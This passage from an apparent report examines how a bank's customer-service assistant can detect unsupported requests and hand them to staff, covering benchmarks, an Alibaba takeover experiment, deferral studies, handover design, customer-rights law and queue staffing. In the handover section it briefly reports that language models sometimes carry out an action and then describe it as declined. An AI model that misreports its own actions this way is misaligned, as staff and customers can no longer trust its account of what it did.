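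On BANKING77, this detector had an F1 score of 94% for unsupported requests when a quarter of the intents were supported, and 86% when three quarters were. The second result is more impressive because flagging every request would have scored about 40% in that test, compared with about 86% in the first, where more of the requests were unsupported.

These results are far higher than SCOPE's 18% on the same dataset, but the two are hard to compare. The studies used different encoders and treated different intents as unsupported, and Xu and colleagues did not hold false alarms to 5%. With three quarters of the intents known, their average F1 score for supported intents was 70%, compared with 86% for the best earlier methods. They attribute the lower score to their intent classifier, but without a false-alarm rate it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from the detector.

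### Broader and finer representations

Another reply is to use encoders trained on much more varied text than a bank's training phrases. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) combines three general-purpose sentence encoders to detect harmful prompts. The detector learns from about 40,000 harmless prompts and no harmful ones. When set to catch 95% of the offensive messages in one dataset, it flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts, while the best alternative flagged 75.2%.

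The offensive messages were social media posts and the harmless ones were instructions to an assistant, so the detector could have done well partly by recognising the style of a post. This makes the result less relevant to a bank, where a bereaved customer and an account holder often write in much the same words.

Detectors may also lose information when they condense a message. Many average the embeddings of all its tokens, so a single revealing word, such as "late" in "close my late mother's account", has little influence. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-word texts. Familiar texts have one word near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have words near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average cannot separate them. The paper's method learns which tokens to give more weight before it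 measures a text's distance from familiar ones.

They tested the new method on a model that summarises BBC news, with a threshold that let 95% of familiar articles through. On average, it missed 4.7% of unfamiliar texts, down from 27.8% for the best earlier method. It missed essentially none of the Reddit posts and chat conversations but 12.9% of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which are also news. That was a large improvement on the Mahalanobis distance on averaged embeddings, which missed 92.2% of those articles. On a translation task, however, the new method missed 70.4% of unfamiliar texts, compared with 77.1% before. Neither task involves intents, and customers' messages are much shorter than news articles.

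### Drawing the boundary around the service

The third reply is that the critique is right, but a bank needs to know whether any supported intent covers a message, not whether the message came from a different distribution. Li, Wang and colleagues make this point about their paraphrases, which changed the wording of requests that the service still covered. A detector of unsupported requests should therefore let them through. The linear readout flagged only 13% of them, far fewer than the distance scores did. But its near-chance result on the other banking intents shows that it had not learned which requests the service covered.

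Li and colleagues also recommend separating the two kinds of change. They would rather have a classifier that handles new wording than a detector that flags it.

A language model can work from a written list of the intents a service handles. Given such a list, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught more of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests than a trained RoBERTa did (section 4). Rodrigues and Vas found that Haiku also identified intents from garbled wording more accurately than a simple classifier based on word frequencies. They converted 120 requests to synthetic speech, added noise and transcribed the result. At the highest noise level, where nearly 29% of the words were wrong, Haiku identified 92.5% of the intents, compared with 80.0% for the word-frequency classifier.

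But most of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests are far from banking, so Haiku's catch rate may be lower than 85.6% for requests close to it. A list of short intent names may also leave unclear which requests the service covers. "Close an account" does not specify whose account, so the model might reasonably include the dead mother's. The bank would have to write "close an account that the customer owns", and it can add such conditions only for cases it has thought of.

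### From benchmarks to customer traffic

The catch rate depends heavily on how many near and far requests a benchmark's designers include. Arshinov and colleagues divide the unfamiliar examples, which include strings of random letters, equally among the available grades of distance. Random letters are easy to recognise and rarely cause mistakes such as closing the wrong account.

*Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (Schneider, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence from a live assistant. The assistant runs on a smartwatch and handles emergency calls, health measurements and general questions for elderly and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. It flagged requests that fell below Dialogflow's confidence threshold, which were 6% to 7% of the total. The researchers took six months of flagged requests from more than 500 users, removed duplicates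 and mid-conversation replies, and labelled the remaining 3,030.

| What the flagged recording contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Speech or noise not meant for the assistant | 2,138 | 70.6% |
| A clear request that the assistant supported | 731 | 24.1% |
| A clear request that it did not support | 103 | 3.4% |
| A vague request, or several at once | 58 | 1.9% |

A text chat would have hardly any accidental recordings. With those excluded, 82% of the flags were supported requests and 12% were clearly unsupported ones. Supported requests made up 78% of the flags in section 4's example, so that example was not too pessimistic. However, the smartwatch percentages count each distinct message once, and common requests would count for more in the actual workload.

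Schneider and colleagues also trained classifiers to sort the flags. A simple classifier on top of a general sentence encoder had the best F1 score for finding real requests among the accidental recordings. It was 90.8% accurate and took about 40 milliseconds, nearly all of it for the encoder. The small language models they tried were less accurate and slower. The classifier had learned from labelled flags from the same assistant, so this result supports training on a service's own traffic. But it discarded 10% of the real requests, which matters on a device that people use to call for help.

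None of this reveals how many unsupported requests the smartwatch assistant missed, because the researchers collected only messages below the confidence threshold.

Zaera and colleagues labelled every message in their sample from a commercial assistant, whether or not it had been flagged, and their fine-tuned system caught about 70% of the out-of-scope ones (section 4). IBM's detector caught 55% on the data that represents real businesses (section 2). Both figures are better estimates for a bank than SCOPE's 94%, though neither separates near requests from far ones.

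The bank's own rate would take some effort to measure. If its detector catches 140 of the 200 out-of-scope requests a day, the other 60 are among the 9,370 messages it lets through. An employee who read 1,000 of those messages at random would find about six of the 60.

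## Whether people do better on the cases handed to them

Flagging a request prevents harm only if the employee who receives it handles it correctly. Chow's rule assumes that employees never make mistakes, while learning-to-defer methods estimate how often they do (section 3).

According to the figures in earlier sections, the detector flags 630 requests a day, 140 of them out of scope and 490 supported. If the assistant acted on all of them, it would get all 140 out-of-scope requests wrong and, at an error rate of 8%, about 39 of the supported ones. At £60 per error, that would cost about £10,750. Handing over all 630 costs £3,780, plus £60 for every mistake an employee makes. The handovers save money only if the bank's employees get at least 82% of the flagged requests right.

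For the out-of-scope requests alone, handovers would be worthwhile even if employees did much worse. The assistant always gets these requests wrong, so a £6 handover is worthwhile if the employee has more than a 10% chance of getting the request right. The customer can therefore still have a poor chance of the right outcome even when a handover is better than letting the assistant act.

### The Alibaba experiment

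The largest test of human takeover in customer service ran on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, published in May 2026, covers 647 workers and 680,676 chats. For the first two weeks, the workers handled every chat themselves. On 15 August, Alibaba gave an AI agent to 302 of them, chosen at random, while the other 345 kept working without it until the end of the month.

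The agent could handle only standard issues, which made up 5.8% of all chats in the study. Workers supervised these chats while dealing with other customers, averaging about three open chats at once. They could take over from the agent at any time, and Alibaba's monitoring software could also transfer a chat to them.

In one example, a customer paid 653 but received a refund of only 598, and the agent replied that there was no issue with the refund. The worker who took over found a service fee that the customer hadn't claimed and refunded the rest.

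Alibaba chose at random which workers got the agent, so differences between the two groups are good evidence of its overall effect. Chats about standard issues ended about 15% sooner when the worker had the agent, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same issue within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant.

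Workers with the agent got slightly higher ratings, by 0.09 points, on the chats it could not handle, perhaps because they switched away from those chats less often. Across all chats, service was about 3% faster, with no clear change in ratings or repeat contacts.

### Results by type of takeover

The researchers then examined 11,069 chats that the agent had started. Workers took over from the agent in 65% of them. In a technical escalation, the software detected a request that was beyond the agent's abilities. In an emotional escalation, it detected that the customer was frustrated or doubted the service. Workers also took over some chats before the software raised any alarm. The table compares each group with similar chats that workers had handled without the agent.

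| What happened | Chats | Duration, as published | Duration, converted | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 | 19.1% longer | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 954 | 40.8% longer | 50% longer | Up 6.0 points | Down 0.928 |
| Worker took over unprompted | 1,362 | 9.5% longer | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.524 |
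| Agent finished alone | 3,874 | 64.6% shorter | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.858 |

The published durations are differences between logarithms, read as percentages. This reading is close enough for small changes but misleading for large ones, so the table also gives the figures converted to true percentages.

Technical escalations are the closest match to an out-of-scope flag. Their average rating was within 0.01 points of the average for human-only chats, with a margin of error of about 0.17 points either way. People apparently made up for the agent's limits, though the chats were longer.

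But human-only service is a modest standard. Across the whole study, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within a week. Ratings and repeat contacts also don't show whether the worker took the correct action. A bank employee could please a bereaved daughter by closing her mother's account at once, even if the daughter had no authority to request it.

The comparisons in the table are also weaker evidence than the overall results, because they use matching rather than randomisation. Alibaba chose at random which workers had the agent, but not which chats escalated. The researchers paired each of the agent's chats with one that a worker had handled alone, matching them on the type of issue, the customer's history, the worker's past performance, and the tone and urgency of the first message.

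Everyone in the emotional group had shown signs of frustration or doubt, while the matched chats began similarly but also included customers who stayed calm. Some of the 0.928-point gap would therefore appear even if the workers had done everything right after taking over. The technical group probably has a similar bias, since its chats turned out to be harder than they first looked, and this makes its good results more impressive.

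The chats that the agent finished alone were probably easier than their matches, so difficult customers are unlikely to explain their lower ratings. Repeat contacts did not rise in this group, and the researchers suspect that customers disliked how the agent communicated rather than its solutions.

### Less effort after late takeovers

Workers seem to have put less effort into the emotional escalations. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 in technical escalations. A language model also rated their messages, and its ratings agreed closely with human assessors' on a sample of 500 chats. Workers took the initiative in 44% of emotional escalations, compared with about 57% of the other takeovers. They also asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions, though they showed about as much empathy.

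Some of the other evidence for reduced effort is less convincing. Workers accounted for 43% of the exchanges in emotional escalations and 65% in technical ones, but part of this gap exists because the agent had already been talking for longer before the emotional escalations. Workers also replied about a second more slowly in emotional escalations, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers attribute this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying once they believe their efforts make no difference. Pay may also have contributed. Workers earned a quality bonus on ordinary chats, but their pay for chats about standard issues depended on volume, which gave them little financial reason to persist with an angry customer.

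Emotional alarms tended to come late in a chat, when the customer was already very unhappy. Technical alarms and unprompted takeovers came much earlier. Workers put in similar effort after either of these, so the researchers conclude that the timing of a takeover matters more than who starts it. However, they did not randomize the timing, so the late takeovers may have involved more difficult customers.

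If timing does matter, it favors a detector that checks the first message. An employee who receives the message about the dead mother straight away can begin with a sympathetic reply, but has to begin with an apology if the assistant has already asked the daughter three questions about closing an account. A language model that questions customers before any handover (section 4) can reduce the number of handovers but may make the rest harder to handle.

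The bank also has to decide whether the same employees should both supervise the assistant and handle ordinary chats. Specialist supervisors might notice trouble sooner, but they would deal mostly with frustrated customers and could lose touch with ordinary work. Alibaba avoided this by giving employees both jobs, and ratings for the ordinary chats rose slightly.

### When people find the same cases hard

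Taobao's workers could ask customers questions, but people in a study of wildlife photographs had to judge from what they were shown. The study, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), used pictures from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Most of these pictures contain no animal. An AI system classified the clear pictures and deferred to a person when its score fell in an uncertain range.

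On ordinary pictures, individual volunteers agreed with the consensus about 96% of the time. The researchers then recruited 198 people online and showed them 80 pictures that the system had deferred, chosen so that the system's own guess was right on exactly half. Without any information from the system, participants were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better on pictures the system had guessed correctly (66.3%) than on the others (50.5%).

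So the system had handed over pictures that people also found hard. A bank that measured its employees' accuracy on ordinary requests could therefore badly overestimate their accuracy on flagged ones.

How far this applies to a bank depends on why its assistant flags a request. "Card thing again" resembles the deferred pictures, because an employee who sees only those words has little more to go on than the intent model. But an employee can immediately understand the message about the dead mother. Employees should therefore have a larger advantage on clear out-of-scope requests than on vague ones, which favours a detector that can find the clear ones. For vague requests, the employee's main advantage is being able to ask the customer a question.

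### What reviewers are told

Bondi and colleagues also varied whether each picture came with a note that the AI had deferred, the AI's guess, both or neither. Every participant saw 20 pictures of each kind. The table shows how often they were right. The two figures for pictures with a guess were calculated from the published averages.

| | AI's guess hidden | AI's guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the deferral | 58.4% | 56–57% |
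| Told that the AI had deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

Participants did best when they knew about the deferral but did not see the guess. The researchers suggest that the note led people to expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder, though they did not test this.

Showing the guess without the note raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the guess was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. Correct guesses had less room to help because people could usually answer those pictures correctly on their own. At these rates, showing guesses improves overall accuracy only if more than 63% of them are right, and on these pictures half were. People were more likely to follow the guess when they were unsure of their own answer.

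The researchers do not expect the same pattern in every setting, and a study of clinicians found that announcing a deferral can do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 US doctors and other clinicians written cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had to decide whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none.

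Every clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. For those six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's predictions. The other 134 saw only the predictions that were mostly right, with each of the others replaced by a message that the model "defers to you". These clinicians first had to confirm that the message did not mean the patient was free of the condition. The table covers only the conditions on which the AI was mostly wrong and could therefore defer.

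| | Correct decisions | Treated a condition the patient did not have | Failed to treat a condition the patient had |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI's prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI defers | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the bad predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to about its original level. But clinicians missed 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. Their diagnoses followed the same pattern.

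The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or the order of the cases may explain part of the increase. This problem does not affect the comparison between the two groups with AI, in which deferring left about as many conditions untreated as showing a prediction that was usually wrong.

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Despite the instructions, some clinicians may have taken the deferral to mean that the AI had found nothing. The AI also showed predictions for the patient's other conditions, which may have drawn attention away from the one it left out. Among clinicians who had used similar tools before, the miss rate was only 2 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among the rest. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

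The second explanation may account for the difference between the two studies. Each wildlife picture required one decision, so participants who knew about the deferral knew what they had to decide. The clinicians had three decisions to make, and the AI appeared to have dealt with some of them. A customer's message can also raise several matters. If the daughter writes, "my mother has died, and how much is in her account?" and the employee's screen shows a balance enquiry and leaves the rest blank, the employee may give her the balance and overlook the death.

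### What the handover should carry

The employee first needs the customer's full message in the customer's own words. A summary from the assistant could repeat the misreading that made the handover necessary. For example, "Customer wants to close account" doesn't mention that someone has died or whose account it is.

The employee also needs the reason for the flag, worded as something to check. "Not classified" could lead the employee to make the mistake that the clinicians may have made. A clearer message would be "This may not match any service the assistant offers. Read the whole message before acting." If the customer asked for a person, the handover should include that, so the employee knows the customer may already be annoyed.

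A list of actions already taken should come from the bank's records rather than the assistant's account of the chat. Language models occasionally carry out an action and then describe it as declined (section 4). If the assistant has started to close the account, the employee has to stop the closure before doing anything else.

Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, gives a similar list for AI agents that hand tasks to people, including the conversation, the original request, any partial results, the state of the task and a readable explanation of what went wrong. The paper's experiment provides little evidence about whether such a list helps. Adding a monitor raised the agent's success rate from 75.8% to 83.6%, but handovers cannot explain most of the improvement, because the monitor handed over only 3 of 517 tasks and only one of those ended in success.

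It is less clear whether the bank should show employees the intent model's guess. The guess would be right for about 451 of the 630 flagged requests, or 72%, if the model were as accurate on flagged supported requests as on ordinary ones. That is above the 63% from the wildlife study, so showing the guess might help employees on average. But the guess would be wrong for all 140 out-of-scope requests, which are the ones the detector is meant to find. It is safer to hide the guess until the employee has recorded their own reading of the message, and then show it so that an employee who disagrees can look again.

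A handover for the bereavement message might look like this:

| Item | What the employee sees |
|---|---|
| Customer's words | "My mother has died, what happens to her account?" |
| Reason for the flag | May not match any service the assistant offers. Read the whole message before acting. |
| Actions already taken | None. The account is open. |
| Assistant's guess | Hidden until the employee has chosen a category |

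The bank should also record what the employee does next. Under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a person who changes an AI's proposal saves the change and the reason for it. They can also mark whether they reworded the same decision or made a different one. If employees mostly reword the assistant's replies to flagged requests, the detector is probably flagging too much. If they often change the decision, that suggests the flags are justified. The protocol also advises companies to keep sensitive details out of the permanent log and store a reference to them instead, which would suit messages about a death.

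### Handovers that customers and staff can start

The detector's score cannot be used to find the out-of-scope requests the detector missed, but the customer may notice the mistake. If the assistant replies to the bereaved daughter with "I can help you close your account", she can see that it has misunderstood her. She should be able to reach a person at that point, even if the detector scored her message as familiar.

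Employees who supervise chats also need to be able to take them over unprompted. On Taobao, the chats that workers took over unprompted went better than the emotional escalations. The researchers read the transcripts and suggest that workers were responding to technical problems and early signs of frustration.

An employee can also act on facts unrelated to whether a request is familiar. *CHAP* includes an invented example in which a driver reports a car accident to an insurer and mentions that it happened on the way to their mother's funeral. The claim is routine, but the insurer's AI marks the driver as recently bereaved, and a fixed rule sends the claim to a senior employee within four hours, whatever its size. An employee who saw the same remark in a live chat could take over at once.

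Pressing a "speak to a person" button should pause any action that the assistant has not finished. Otherwise the account may be closed by the time an employee reads the message. The bank should save the messages that came before each handover, since some will be requests that the detector missed. They will not be a representative sample of the requests it missed, because many customers ask for a person for other reasons and some give up without asking.

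If the assistant files a request in the wrong category without saying so, customers won't know to press the button. Before an action that is hard to undo, the assistant should therefore state what it is about to do and wait for an answer. For example, asking a daughter "I'm going to close the account in your mother's name. Is that what you want?" gives her a chance to stop it.

### Legal rights to reach a person

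Some companies will have to let customers reach a person whether or not they use a detector. Spain's new customer service law, *Ley 10/2025* (BOE, 2025), allows companies to use AI, but according to its preamble, customers who want personal attention must be able to get it from trained staff. Tirant (2025), a legal publisher, explains that the law prohibits exclusively automated customer service.

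The law has been in force since 28 December 2025, but companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt their services (KPMG, 2026). Spain's general consumer law already required companies that serve customers by phone or electronically to guarantee direct personal attention.

The new law applies to providers of basic services of general interest, whatever their size, and to other companies that pass 250 workers, €50 million in annual turnover or €43 million in assets. The law firm Monlex advises companies to let customers move from a bot to a person at any point in a conversation, including the start.

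Palá Laguna (2026), in *Los servicios de atención al cliente de las entidades financieras*, explains that the law also reforms the customer service rules for financial firms, with special provisions for consumers. The financial sector's own rules take priority, and the general law applies only where they leave a matter open. The preamble lists the articles that do not apply to financial firms, and the article on personal attention is not among them. This suggests that the article covers a Spanish bank where the sector's rules do not settle the matter, though the Bank of Spain and the other financial supervisors, rather than the consumer authorities, would enforce the rules.

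Two US senators proposed a similar right in July 2025, in the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (US Congress, 2025). The bill would require a business that uses AI for customer service to say so at the start of each contact, and to tell customers that they can ask for a person, if possible by saying a word such as "agent". Anyone who asked would have the right to an immediate transfer to a person in the United States. Businesses would have to certify each year to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, whether they had complied.

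None of this binds companies yet. congress.wiki's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, an unofficial page about the House version, showed no progress in the four months after 12 August 2025. The customer service duties would begin a year after the bill became law, so they could not apply in early December 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

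The proposal is partly about jobs. One of its sponsors, Senator Ruben Gallego, wants to protect the country's roughly three million call centre workers, according to CBS News (2025), which also reports that about 70% of Americans find automated phone systems frustrating. Industry analysts quoted in *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support* (Mitchell, 2025) warn that the bill could create more problems than it solves.

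A right to speak to a person on request helps customers who know they need one. The bereaved daughter may not ask until after the assistant has closed the account, so the bank would still need a detector or a confirmation step to protect her.

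## Choosing the threshold and staffing the queue

Every flag takes an employee's time, and every miss can cost the customer or the bank money. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 requests a day and 5% of them are out of scope, rather than the 2% in earlier examples. Its detector has a false-alarm rate of 5%. A miss costs £40 on average, and a handover costs £4.

The table compares the two catch rates from section 5: 94%, for requests from another domain, and 18%, for near requests.

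| Per day | No detector | 94% catch rate | 18% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests flagged | 0 | 470 | 90 |
| Supported requests flagged | 0 | 475 | 475 |
| Total handovers | 0 | 945 | 565 |
| Share of flags that are correct | – | 50% | 16% |
| Misses | 500 | 30 | 410 |
| Cost of handovers | £0 | £3,780 | £2,260 |
| Cost of misses | £20,000 | £1,200 | £16,400 |
| Total cost | £20,000 | £4,980 | £18,660 |

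The better detector saves about £15,000 a day and the worse one £1,340, although both have the same false-alarm rate.

These totals assume that employees handle every flagged request correctly, which they may not (section 6). They also leave out the intent model's errors on supported requests. If the model misclassifies 8% of those requests, about 38 of the 475 false alarms would happen to prevent a mistake, so the detector is worth slightly more than the table shows.

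### When the detector stops paying

A detector saves money if the misses it prevents would have cost more than all its handovers. With γ for the cost of a handover and L for the cost of a miss, the condition is:

share of flags that are correct > γ / L

This is Chow's rule applied to all the flags at once. In the example, γ / L is 0.1, and both detectors pass. If the handover still costs £4, the detector with a 94% catch rate pays for itself when a miss costs more than about £8, and the other does when a miss costs more than about £25.

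| Cost of a miss | No detector | 94% catch rate | 18% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | £2,500 | £3,930 | £4,310 |
| £20 | £10,000 | £4,380 | £10,460 |
| £40 | £20,000 | £4,980 | £18,660 |
| £200 | £100,000 | £9,780 | £84,260 |

The share of correct flags also depends on how common out-of-scope requests are, known as the base rate. If π is the base rate, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

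share of flags that are correct = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

With a 94% catch rate, half the flags are correct when 5% of requests are out of scope, but only 16% are correct when 1% are. The share falls because there are more supported requests relative to out-of-scope ones, and so more false alarms for each correct flag, even though the detector recognises both kinds of request as well as before.

At the original prices, the better detector saves money if more than about 0.6% of requests are out of scope, and the worse one only if more than about 3% are. At the earlier base rate of 2%, a bank would pay £8,664 a day with the worse detector and £8,000 with none. A bank therefore needs to know its base rate before it buys a detector, and it can only find out by labelling a random sample of requests.

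### A separate threshold for each action

The £40 is an average over mistakes with very different costs. In section 3, closing an account by mistake cost £60 and showing an unwanted balance cost £8. The model outputs an intent before the program acts, so the program can apply a different threshold to each intent.

Suppose the intent model labels 200 messages a day as account closures, of which 40 are out of scope, and 3,000 as balance enquiries, of which 100 are out of scope. The table shows the daily cost of four settings if a handover still costs £4.

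| Setting | Account closures | Balance enquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | £2,400 | £800 |
| 5% false alarms, 50% caught | £1,312 | £1,180 |
| 20% false alarms, 80% caught | £736 | £2,800 |
| Flag everything | £800 | £12,000 |

The best single setting for both intents is the second, which costs £2,492 in total. Using the third setting for closures and no detector for balances would cost £1,536.

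Sending every closure to an employee costs only £64 a day more than the best detector setting. It also protects customers whose messages look familiar, such as the bereaved daughter's. For a rare action that is expensive to get wrong, a bank may not need a detector.

### Staff hours and waiting times

At eight minutes each, 945 handovers take 126 staff hours. The £4 price per handover equals a wage of £30 an hour, but it covers only the time employees spend on handovers. A bank also has to pay them while they wait for the next one.

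If the service is open for ten hours a day, about 95 handovers arrive every hour and require 12.6 hours of work. Twelve employees could not keep up. Thirteen could, on average, but customers would often wait a long time, because requests arrive in bunches, some take longer than others, and employees can't save idle time for a later rush.

The standard formula for a queue with several employees shows how quickly waits grow. It assumes that requests arrive at random, handling times vary widely and nobody gives up:

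average wait = chance that everyone is busy × average handling time / (c − a)

Here c is the number of employees and a is the hours of work that arrive each hour. As a gets close to c, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait grows without limit.

| Employees | Share of time busy | Chance of having to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 97% | 87% | 17.5 minutes |
| 14 | 90% | 61% | 3.5 minutes |
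| 15 | 84% | 42% | 1.4 minutes |
| 16 | 79% | 28% | 39 seconds |

Cutting the team from 14 to 13 would save £300 a day and make the average wait five times as long, at 17.5 minutes. This is a long-run average, so if the queue starts empty each morning, the average wait would not get that high in one day. But a team of 13 would have almost no spare time to recover from a busy hour.

Eight minutes may also be too low. At Alibaba, chats that employees took over after a technical escalation lasted 19.1% longer than similar chats that employees handled alone, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. The same increase here would bring the total to 15.0 hours of work per hour, so 15 employees would have no spare time and the queue would keep growing.

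One more employee costs £300 a day in wages, roughly as much as seven or eight misses. A bank that raises the threshold to avoid hiring that employee loses money if the detector then misses ten more requests a day. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), which models a chatbot that handles requests before they reach staff, finds that the chatbot's training, the number of employees and the rules for passing on requests affect one another. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) adds that a company has to decide how to divide its employees among several queues while it is still learning how well they and the chatbot perform.

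### An outage

Suppose the bank's payment system fails and the share of out-of-scope requests rises to 20%. With a 94% catch rate, the detector flags 2,280 requests a day, which take 304 staff hours. This assumes the total stays at 10,000 requests a day, although an outage would probably raise it too.

During an outage, 228 requests arrive each hour, but fifteen employees can handle only about 112. After two hours, some 230 customers are waiting, and the last of them will wait about two hours. When the outage ends, the team can handle only 18 more customers an hour than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes nearly 13 more hours.

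At the 18% catch rate, the detector would flag only 760 requests a day. The 15 employees could handle these comfortably, but the assistant would act on the 1,640 out-of-scope requests the detector missed. A manager who looked only at the queue would see little evidence of these errors.

A company's safety rules may require a person to review certain requests. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) prove that if these requests arrive faster, on average, than employees can handle them, every threshold either lets the queue grow without end or breaks the company's rules. The company can fix this only by adding staff or accepting fewer requests.

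The bank can stay within that average and still be short of staff on some days. If one day in ten is like the outage, it needs about 144 staff hours a day on average, and 15 employees provide 150. But on the day of the outage, it is 154 hours short and leaves more than 1,100 customers unserved. For this reason, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits employees' work for each batch of cases, such as a day's, rather than for a whole month.

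### What to do when the queue is full

A callback lets the customer stop waiting but saves no staff time. It moves the work to a quieter hour, so it helps with a short rush but not when every hour is busy. A question about a dead relative's account can usually wait until the afternoon, but a report of a stolen card needs an immediate answer.

Refusing requests shortens the queue at once, but many customers will try again. If 60% do so after each refusal, customers make an average of 2.5 attempts each. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) includes this effect in a model of overloaded phone lines for US food benefits, where callers who give up dial again and add to the congestion. Refusal works better when it comes with an answer. During an outage, many people ask about the same problem, so a notice that payments are down may be all they need.

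The assistant can also take a partial action that will be harmless however the employee later interprets the message. It can temporarily block a card that may be stolen, or leave the dead mother's account open and record the daughter's message. *SARC* (2026) requires a time limit for each kind of escalation, based on how long the action remains reversible. If no employee can respond within that limit, the system must refuse the action by default. A bank that uses this rule will sometimes delay a legitimate account closure, but a delay is much easier to fix than a mistaken closure.

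The fourth option is to raise the detector's threshold so that it flags fewer requests. Suppose the new threshold cuts false alarms to 1% and the catch rate to 50%. On the day of the outage, flags fall from 2,280 to 1,080, which the 15 employees can handle in a combined 144 hours, but misses rise from 120 to 1,000. The extra misses cost the bank £35,200, while it saves £4,800 on handovers. Keeping the old threshold and covering the 154 missing hours with overtime, at one and a half times the normal wage, would cost about £6,900, if enough people were available.

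There is a sound argument for raising the threshold by some amount. Each new handover delays everyone who joins the queue after it, so its true cost is higher when the queue is long. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add this delay to the cost of the handover itself. The system hands over only if the expected cost of a wrong answer is greater than the two combined. When at most one case can leave the queue at a time, the total cost of waiting for b cases to clear is:

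h × b(b + 1) / 2μ

Here h is the cost of keeping one case waiting for one period, and μ is the chance that an employee finishes a case in that period. A queue of 20 costs nearly four times as much to clear as a queue of 10.

Wang and Rachev prove a similar result, that the best threshold rises as the queue grows. They also prove that it should fall when the automated system becomes less reliable, as long as the added risk outweighs the added congestion. An outage both lengthens the queue and makes more of the assistant's answers wrong. A bank that responds only to the queue would relax its checks just as they became more valuable. It could instead raise the threshold for balance enquiries and leave it unchanged for account closures.

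A higher threshold also reduces what the bank learns. In the system that Saketos and colleagues study, only an employee's review shows whether an automated answer was right. If early results make one kind of answer look more reliable than it is, the system stops sending those answers to employees and nobody discovers the mistake. Their algorithm therefore assumes the lowest plausible accuracy given the reviews so far, and sends employees more cases at first. Checking a random sample of the accepted answers would also solve the problem, but it takes staff time that an overloaded bank doesn't have.

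### How containment targets reward misses

Qian and colleagues report that businesses judge their assistants by containment rate. In the example, this rate is 100% with no detector, 94% at the 18% catch rate and 91% at the 94% catch rate. The options with higher containment rates cost the bank more. A manager with a containment target would switch off the detector, and the bank would lose £15,000 a day.

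The measure has some use because unnecessary handovers waste money, but it counts only the cost of flags, not the harm from misses.

Targets can also make it harder for customers to get past the assistant to a person. In Call Centre Helper's *Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation*, a customer describes a bot that kept repeating the same explanation and offered no alternative until the customer demanded a transfer. The article blames the company's focus on containment, but that explanation is a guess based on one call. The software vendor CallMiner also published the piece on its blog.

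Surveys suggest that customers remember such calls. Gartner (2026), a research firm, reports that only 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human* (Davison, 2026) describes a Gartner survey of 3,566 customers. Half found service easier when companies used generative AI, but 87% considered it essential to be able to reach a person. A miss may therefore lead to more calls to employees later, from customers who no longer trust the assistant.

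Veiga (2026), in *Customer service shifts toward agentic AI*, reports from a trade event that some of the industry now prefers to measure whether the customer's problem was solved. One approximation is the share of customers who come back soon afterwards. Rules proposed in New York City would require businesses to count the interactions they resolved without a transfer, and those with customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours, according to *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a blog post by Chatbots Behaving Badly. The post adds that the required logs would not record whether the employee fixed the problem.

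A bank can also compare how often the assistant offers a handover with how often customers actually reach a person. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) did this in a live test that randomly assigned 2,674 users to an old or a new version of an assistant. The new version offered to connect users to a person in 2.49% of its responses, down from 9.56%, and transferred users who had asked for a person in 3.08%, down from 5.60%. But the overall handover rate was 8.20%, close to the old version's 8.56%. If the new version had been preventing people who needed help from reaching a person, that rate should have fallen too.

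The comparison can't reveal misses that customers don't notice. To find those, the bank has to read messages that the detector let through. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about three misses with the 94% catch rate and 43 with the 18% one, so one sample would be enough to distinguish the two detectors.

### What wrong answers have cost companies

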